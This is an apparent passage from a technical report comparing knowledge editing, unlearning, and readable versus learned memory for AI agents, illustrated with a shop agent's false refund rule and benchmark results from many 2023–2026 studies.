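| Method | Same question, old test | Same question, realistic test | Reworded question, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer (FT-M) | 100.0% | 56.0% | 57.6% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| MEMIT (ROME for many facts at once) | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% |
| WISE (a separate memory module) | 91.0% | 12.1% | 13.8% |
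| GRACE (a separate memory module) | 99.9% | 1.8% | 10.3% |

WISE and GRACE did badly mainly because the models followed the right answer with wrong information. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models or methods may do better. But if the manager corrected the refund limit with the best of these methods, the agent would probably still get it wrong for many wordings of the question.

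### Whether the consequences change too

A shop that corrects its agent's refund limit needs the agent to follow the new limit as well as state it. The edit has failed if the agent says that refunds of €50 or more need approval but then issues a €300 refund without asking.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether such consequences follow in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits. If an edit moves Lionel Messi to another team, for example, the league he plays in and his country of residence may have to change too. Another edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The tests then ask:

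- whether the new sibling also has Prince as a sibling
- what the siblings of Prince do for a living
- who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are (Prince founded it)
- who the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson are (his full name)
- whether Tyka Nelson is still his sibling
- whether his mother is still the same person

On five models, three editing methods changed the target fact but often failed these tests. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing what a model associates with "The Space Needle" doesn't change what it associates with "the iconic landmark in Seattle", so both need an edit.

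The best scores on RippleEdits came from stating the new fact in the prompt. This favours readable memory, because it suggests that a sentence in the prompt can correct a model's reasoning better than a change to its weights. However, the false rule would stay in the weights and could affect the agent's behaviour again whenever the correction was missing from the prompt.

There is little recent evidence on whether correcting one fact also updates the facts that follow from it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used 100 edits from RippleEdits, but scored only those that passed a first check. Between 18 and 99 edits passed, depending on the model and method, so the scores don't show which method best updates the facts that follow.

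### Unrelated facts and repeated edits

Editing one belief mainly affects answers about subjects whose keys resemble the edited one, so tests on unrelated questions can miss the damage. Yang and colleagues' finding that a single edit changed few answers to unrelated questions is therefore only limited reassurance. Meng and colleagues had already warned that questions about randomly chosen facts detect this damage poorly. The title of a newer paper, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), raises the same doubt. Questions about supplier invoices and discounts would test the manager's agent better than unrelated ones, such as the date of a clock tower in London.

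Repeated edits do much more damage. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, the average success rate fell to about 10%. A shop that made 20 corrections a week would reach 1,000 in a year.

The small example suggests one way this could happen. Suppose the manager notices the damage to the rule about supplier invoices and makes a second edit to restore it. This edit has to take back 0.6 of the first correction at the key (0.6, 0.8), and 0.6 of that change spills over to the key for customer refunds:

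0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The refund rule has now lost 36% of its correction. She could correct it again, but that would disturb the invoice rule again. Calculating both edits together avoids this conflict, and MEMIT was designed to make edits in batches this way, but a shop finds its mistakes one at a time.

### Training a model to forget

Unlearning starts from examples of what the model should forget and examples of what it should keep. Xu and colleagues write the aim of most methods as making this sum small:

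J = λ_f L_forget + λ_r L_retain + γ Ω

L_forget is high while the model still gives the unwanted answers, L_retain is high when it does badly on the examples to keep, and Ω measures how far the model's weights have moved. The coefficients λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's error on the examples to forget. This can damage its writing in general. A later method, NPO, reduces an example's influence on training as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. Another, RMU, pushes the model's internal state towards a fixed random vector whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

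In practice, forgetting more usually means losing more. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, took models trained on 200 invented authors and tried to remove ten of them. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the right answer:

| Model and method | Ten authors to forget | Other 190 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning | 49.8 | 50.2 |
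| Llama-3.1-8B after the gentler GD | 43.5 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after NPO | 27.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B before unlearning | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B after KL minimisation | 16.8 | 19.1 |

The unlearned models also tended to invent an answer instead of saying they didn't know. For bank details, an invented answer is better than a true one. But an agent that had unlearned the refund rule might make up a limit of €400, so it would also have to be trained on the correct rule.

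A learned habit may be easier to isolate than a fact. Xu and colleagues describe ToolDelete, which removes a model's ability to use particular tools. After it removed 20% of the tools, the score on tasks that needed them fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while the score for the other tools hardly changed. But "use this tool" has a clearer boundary than "pay without asking", which is right for small refunds and wrong for large ones.

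### How removed knowledge returns

Unlearning can make an answer unlikely without removing the information behind it. Xu and colleagues list several ways testers have recovered such answers, including unusual prompts, repeated sampling, further training and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save space.

Quantization could undo unlearning by rounding away small changes to the weights. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.408. If the developer then stores the weights to two decimal places, both numbers become 0.41.

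Further training is a greater risk for an agent with learned memory, because the agent trains again whenever it learns something. If the shop updates its agent every week on recent cases, old refund logs could bring the rule back. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing again after later updates. The test also needs a comparison model that had never learned the rule and is then trained on the same new cases. If both models start paying €300 refunds, they learned the rule from the new cases, and the earlier deletion may have worked.

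Some unlearning methods try to keep the deleted knowledge from being recovered. One alternates between looking for changes to the model's internal states that recover the knowledge and training the model to resist them. This takes more computation, and a model that resists one kind of recovery may not resist another.

### Deleting from weights and notes together

An agent may have the rule in both its weights and its notes. If the manager deletes only the note, the agent could write it again from what it learned in training. If she changes only the weights, the agent could read the rule in the note, act on it and learn it again from the record. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this backflow.

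The system cleans the external memory first, so that the training step doesn't teach the model what it is supposed to forget. It blocks the unwanted entries from search results and uses a record of dependencies to find the summaries made from them. It removes items that rest only on deleted entries, keeps those that also rest on other entries, and marks outdated text. The system then trains the model on the remaining material as usual, while making its answers to questions about the deleted material resemble those of a network with random weights. This is meant to make the model unsure instead of confidently wrong.

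Wang and colleagues tested deletion on a medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. After they deleted 100 exam questions, searches no longer returned them, but the model still answered 73.0% of them correctly, down from 89.3%. These percentages are weak evidence of how much the model forgot, because the original model got 91.0% right on similar questions that were not in its training data. A model that had never seen the deleted questions would probably have scored about the same on them.

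A better measure is whether an attacker can tell which questions the model trained on. Changing the weights and cleaning the memory together lowered the attack's score from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 means guessing. Changing only the weights lowered it to 0.583, and cleaning only the memory lowered it to 0.621. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that coordinated deletion can work in a controlled prototype, but not that it would work across several agents or keep working over time.

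Lin and colleagues show that testing the model alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent has forgotten something. The unlearned Qwen3-8B scored 16.8 on the ten authors it was meant to forget, 30.1 when they gave it an external memory, and 36.9 when they added a search tool as well. The unlearning method that seemed most effective when they tested only the weights was the least effective in the complete agent.

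It isn't clear that the missing facts came back, though. Lin and colleagues say in one place that memory restored access to the removed knowledge, and in another that the stored material contained no record of the forgotten authors. In the complete agent, the score for the other authors rose from 19.1 to 63.0, so the extra text may have improved the damaged model's answers in general. A more fluent wrong answer can still share words with the right one.

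### Removing, restoring or retraining

If no precise method is reliable, the shop can replace a larger part of the memory:

| Remedy | What else the shop loses | What the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the adapter or memory module | Everything else that part learned | A memory kept separate from the main model |
| Restore an earlier checkpoint | Everything the model learned afterwards, including corrections | A copy from before the mistake |
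| Retrain without the bad examples | Time, computing power and some of the model's tested behaviour | The training text and a way to find the examples that taught the rule |

Removing a module is the quickest remedy, and it works completely unless the rule is also in another module or in the agent's notes. If the module contains a secret, someone also has to delete the file, because anyone who still has the file can load the module again.

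A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Restoring the copy from 1 December, the day before the agent learned the false rule, would erase everything the agent learned in the seven weeks before the manager found the mistake. It could also bring back bank details that the shop had since removed from the model. Sparse memory fine-tuning lets the shop restore only the slots that one lesson changed, but this wouldn't remove a lesson derived from the rule if that lesson is in different slots, as it may be.

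Retraining gives the cleanest result because the new model never sees the bad examples, but Xu and colleagues warn that it is often infeasible for large models. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same text produce slightly different models, and the shop would have to repeat its other tests. The shop must also find both the refund logs and the supervisor's remark.

For a small module, retraining is much more practical. The shop could restore the copy from 1 December, correct the training text for the seven weeks since then, and retrain on it. It would lose little except computing time. This is probably the best of the remedies for a false rule. But it works only if the shop has kept the training text, so the correction again depends on a readable record.

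### Memory that an agent built for itself

No published study appears to have corrected or removed a belief that an agent trained into its own weights while working. ROME and the methods in *The Mirage of Model Editing* change general knowledge that a model learned before release, or add new facts. Lin and colleagues removed information about invented authors that researchers had put into the model, and Wang and colleagues removed exam questions. ToolDelete removed skills learned from prepared demonstrations.

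An agent's own beliefs would probably be harder to remove than the ones in these studies, where the researchers knew exactly what they wanted to remove and usually had the text it came from. The manager might know only that the agent paid €300 without asking. By contrast, the island agent had written its false belief about stacking blocks in its own files, so Cloos and colleagues could find every mention by reading them.

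## What readable memory costs in performance

Learned memory is harder to read, search and correct than text, so a developer needs a gain in performance to justify it. Readable memory can use tokens each time the model reads it, delay the agent's answers, lose detail when a model turns events into notes, and take people's time to maintain. Comparisons of memory systems often don't separate these drawbacks, and many change the model or the search method along with the format.

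### The price of rereading a note

Suppose the shop's agent has a 5,000-token file of refund rules in its prompt on every turn. Over 1,000 turns, the model reads:

5,000 × 1,000 = 5,000,000 input tokens

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this costs $5. Providers often charge less for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which they can cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price and the file doesn't change, the bill falls to about $0.50. Retrieving only the 500 tokens relevant to each question would cost about the same, but the search might miss the right rule. If a manager who earns $30 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing the file, that also costs the shop $5, so upkeep can easily cost more than the tokens.

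With larger memories, the token cost depends mostly on how much of the memory the agent loads. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that a question costs $0.568 when the prompt contains 7,000 facts and $0.002 when software looks up only the relevant one. Both methods use readable text, but the lookup works only if the software can tell which fact answers the question.

*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compares the cost of using a memory of extracted facts with the cost of rereading a cached conversation of about 100,000 tokens. After one turn, the memory had cost $0.045 and rereading had cost $0.027. The memory became cheaper at about the tenth turn, and by the twentieth it had cost 26% less.

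### Letta's files on LoCoMo

Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) is the best-known evidence that files perform well. Letta put the LoCoMo conversations into files and gave an agent tools to search them. Using GPT-4o mini, the agent answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. Mem0 had reported 68.5% for the best version of its own system. According to Logica Mind, another memory project, Mem0's paper also gave scores for other systems, including 66% for Zep, 58.1% for LangMem and 52.9% for OpenAI's memory.

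Letta's software also computed embeddings for the files, and its rules required the agent to begin with a search by meaning, so the test doesn't show that files beat vector search. The agent could then reword its query and search again any number of times, and Letta credits this repeated searching for the result. Letta also sells the system it tested, and it compared its own run with a competitor's published figure instead of running both systems.

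LoCoMo is also a weak test of long-term memory. Its conversations are invented, and each fits easily into a current model's context window. In Mem0's own tests, a model with the whole conversation in its prompt scored 73%, about the same as Letta's agent. The benchmark mainly tests whether a system can find facts, so it is a poor measure of how well an agent updates its memory or acts on it.

Mem0 (2026) claims 92.5% on LoCoMo, about 24 points above its 2025 score. That gain is over four times the gap between Letta and Mem0 in 2025. Mem0 stored facts as text in both years, so changes other than format must have produced the gain.

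### Twelve systems and their delays

*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 memory systems on 11 datasets and found that none was best overall. Zep did best on questions about many separate sessions, where a model judge marked 48.0% of its answers correct. On database tasks, putting the full record in the prompt produced the most exact matches (48.2%), but MemoChat, an agent with structured notes, completed the most tasks (55.4%). MemOS gave the most exact answers on LoCoMo. Two of the study's researchers work for MemTensor, and one of them is the first author of the paper that introduced MemOS.

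For eight systems, they also compared answer quality with delay. Their quality score combines six measures, scaled so that the worst result on each measure counts as 0 and the best as 100:

| System | Quality score | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| LightMem | 48.3 | 3.7 |
| MemTree | 63.5 | 15.9 |
| MemoryOS | 82.0 | 28.6 |
| Mem0 | 21.4 | 35.9 |
| Cognee | Over 84 | 116.5 |
| Zep | Over 84 | 155.1 |

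These times include building the memory, so a customer wouldn't wait 155 seconds for each answer from Zep. All six systems keep readable text, so the table shows how much readable systems can differ. Systems that updated only a small part of the memory at a time tended to be faster than those that reorganised large parts of it.

The most useful test for lost detail changed only one part of a system. Zhou and colleagues had LightMem store users' messages word for word, in a compressed form without filler words, or as summaries:

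| What LightMem stored | LoCoMo, word overlap with the right answer | LongMemEval, answers containing the right text |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 38.9 | 26.0% |
| Compressed messages | 38.6 | 10.7% |
| Summaries | 15.6 | 11.7% |

This is a fair comparison, and it shows that the loss came from rewriting the text, not from keeping it readable.

Systems can also differ in how much text they give the model. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) tested systems with 66 questions about 81 research papers. Zep's Graphiti had clearly the highest score, but it returned up to 2.6 million characters per question. When every system was limited to about 30,000 characters, ordinary vector search scored 7.25 out of 10, the researchers' own system 7.19, Mem0 6.97 and Graphiti's graph 5.27. The model judge could reliably distinguish systems only when their scores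 differed by about one point, so the first three effectively tied. Zhou and colleagues measured time but not tokens, so Zep may also have benefited from returning more text in their tests.

A database may help an agent more than a folder of notes. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that an agent with a structured memory scored 11.8 points higher on a measure called RHAE than the same agent with notes in files. The structured memory was a single database file that people could inspect. It also showed the agent memories automatically, so the gain may not have come from the format.

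### GitOfThoughts and new problems

*GitOfThoughts* keeps the agent the same and changes only its memory store. Its main question is whether lessons from earlier problems help a model solve new ones. The table shows two runs on difficult science questions and a larger one on mathematics:

| Memory store | 40 science questions | 98 science questions | 500 maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 57.1% | 66.6% |
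| Markdown file | 50.0% | 62.2% | 66.8% |
| Vector database | 62.5% | 48.0% | 68.2% |
| Git | 72.5% | 58.2% | 65.8% |

Git's lead over no memory shrank from 15 points in the first run to one point in the second, which the researchers had planned in advance as a check. Markdown went from worst to best, and the vector database from second to last. None of the differences between a memory store and no memory was statistically clear in any of the three runs. When the researchers repeated the 98 science questions with a second model, all three stores did slightly worse than no memory, but these differences were also within the range of chance. On the maths problems, having the model answer five times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 3.4 points, the only clear gain.

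Memory did help when it contained the same problem or a reworded version of it. On 200 hard maths problems, such examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 12 to 13.5 points and a 32-billion-parameter model's by 22.5 to 28.5. An example with the same method but different numbers didn't help either model. A shop's agent handles many similar refund requests, so it might benefit more from memory than the main tests suggest.

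The Markdown and git stores used word searches while the vector database used embeddings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. The 500-problem run had an uncertainty of about three points either way, so it could have missed a small effect. But the tests give no reason to think that a developer loses accuracy on new problems by keeping lessons in plain files. Speed was not a serious problem either, since a read from a store of 40 lessons took at most 48 milliseconds.

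### Tidy files and human upkeep

When agents use files, searching for them accounts for about 43% of the agents' turns and 28% of their costs, according to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026). Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns per run when the files had plain names and were all in one folder, compared with 7 to 16 when the files had random identifiers for names and were spread over nested folders. Names that help a manager find a file can therefore save tokens too.

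*Librarian Agents* (2026) tests the effect of folders by rearranging files without changing their contents. On 435 questions, putting all the files in one folder raised the number of tokens used for navigation from 3,635 to 5,497, while accuracy changed little, from 55.9% to 57.7%. Shuffling the files into unsuitable folders lowered accuracy to 51.7% without saving tokens, though the drop is small relative to the uncertainty in the scores.

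*Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that organising files roughly halved the work of searching large memories but did not improve answers. As the memories grew, only the strongest model kept the files organised. A team using a weaker model would need people to do some of the tidying or accept less efficient searches.

People also have to check whether the notes are true. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) describes software that checks the structure of an agent's notes and their links to evidence, but can't guarantee that the notes are correct or complete. None of these comparisons measured how long people spend on upkeep. With learned memory, the shop wouldn't have to tidy notes, but it would have to find mistakes by testing what the agent does, which also takes time.

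### Learned memory against text

The strongest recent result for learned memory comes from Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*. Their system encodes each session as an array of numbers, q, and blends it into the existing memory, h:

h_t = z_t h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) q_t

A trained component called a gate sets z_t, the fraction of the old value kept at each session, separately for each number in the memory. If z_t were always 0.9, only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of a session's original contribution would remain after 20 more sessions. The gate can preserve important numbers for longer by setting a higher z_t. Another component turns the finished memory into a LoRA adapter for the model.

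The researchers compared RPMem with text memories, using the same 8-billion-parameter model for all of them. PERMA is a benchmark about users' changing preferences, and the other figures come from a test with 64 sessions:

| | RPMem | Mem0 | Whole history in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on PERMA | 85.5% | 49.8% | 72.5% |
| History tokens per question | 0 | 442 | 28,498 |
| Time to add a session | 0.04 s | 12.6 s | Not measured |
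| Stored size | 36.6 MiB | 20.0 MiB | 0.14 MiB |

On a different benchmark, with histories of about 32,000 tokens, the model also answered faster with RPMem, taking 0.055 seconds per question compared with 4.287 seconds when the whole history was in its prompt.

The accuracy comparison favors RPMem even though the systems share a model, because Zhao and colleagues trained RPMem's gate on examples from each benchmark, while systems such as Mem0 had no such training. In PERMA's hardest setting, the model scored 54.6% with no memory and 65.5% with the correct information in its prompt. RPMem scored 80.6%, so it had probably learned something about answering these questions besides the user's preferences. Training on the benchmark can't explain the whole lead, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data scored only 42.6%.

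RPMem did worse on some measures. On a test of remembering users' preferences, it scored 69.8% to LightMem's 81.3% when ten turns separated the preference from the question. At 300 turns, RPMem scored slightly higher, at 74.8% to 73.5%. RPMem also lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 81.7% to 77.9%, which would matter to a shop that needs its agent to follow refund rules.

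RPMem's learned memory can move to another model if developers train a new component to convert it. This weakens the objection that learned memory is tied to one model, but it doesn't make the memory readable.

A learned memory that uses no tokens per question still costs money to train. Training RPMem's shared components took an estimated 338 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per hour, that is $676, enough to pay for including the shop's 5,000-token note in about 135,000 turns without caching. A provider could spread this cost over many customers. *Engram Injection* (2026) reports that a learned memory of 140 facts needed only six prompt tokens per question, but that comparison excludes training and updates. No published study appears to have compared text and learned memory at the same total cost, including training.

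### When learned memory pays for itself

*GradMem* (2026) gives approximate formulas for working out how many questions about one text a learned memory must answer before it saves computation. Reading a text of c tokens and then answering N questions of q tokens each takes:

T_full ≈ c² + cqN

GradMem instead trains m memory tokens on the text in K steps, each costing R times as much as reading the text once:

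T_GradMem ≈ R(c + m)²K + m² + mqN

Suppose c is 5,000, m is 50, q is 100, R is 3 and K is 5. Training takes about 358 million more units of computation than reading the note once, but each question then takes 495,000 fewer units. The learned version makes up for the extra training computation after about 720 questions, so it would save computation over the shop's 1,000 turns. If the manager changed the rules after 500 questions, the shop would have to train the memory again before the first version had made up for that computation.

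Learned memory can also take up more storage than text. In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026), an adapter used 10.4 MiB to encode 188 bytes of text. The paper recommends text for information that changes continuously or that nobody will use again.

Learned memory can reduce delay as well as computation, depending on when the agent needs it. Hardalov and colleagues place each cartridge at the start of the prompt. If the agent needs another cartridge partway through a conversation, the model has to process the whole conversation again. Their system also searches the original text to choose which cartridges to load, so it still needs a readable copy.

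Some information is hard to put into words, such as what a person's face looks like. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026) describes a learned memory that uses one token for each face, compared with 64 to 576 tokens for an image in the prompt. It was also much more accurate than putting the images in the prompt. But an external index of face embeddings was just as accurate, and keeping the photographs beside such an index would let people check them.

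None of these comparisons tested skills, where supporters expect learned memory to help most.

### An experiment on format alone

Researchers could test format alone by giving the same model the same 100 shop rules as a Markdown file, as database rows and as a cartridge trained from the file. In one round, they would supply the right rule or cartridge for each question, so that search couldn't affect the result. In another, the same search engine would retrieve equal amounts of text from the file and the database, and choose which cartridges to load. If the cartridge's training included practice questions, the model should get the same practice with the text versions.

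The researchers would then change 20 of the rules during the test and measure the total resources each format uses, including those for training, updates and storage. They could also plant the false €500 rule in each version and time how long people take to find and correct it.
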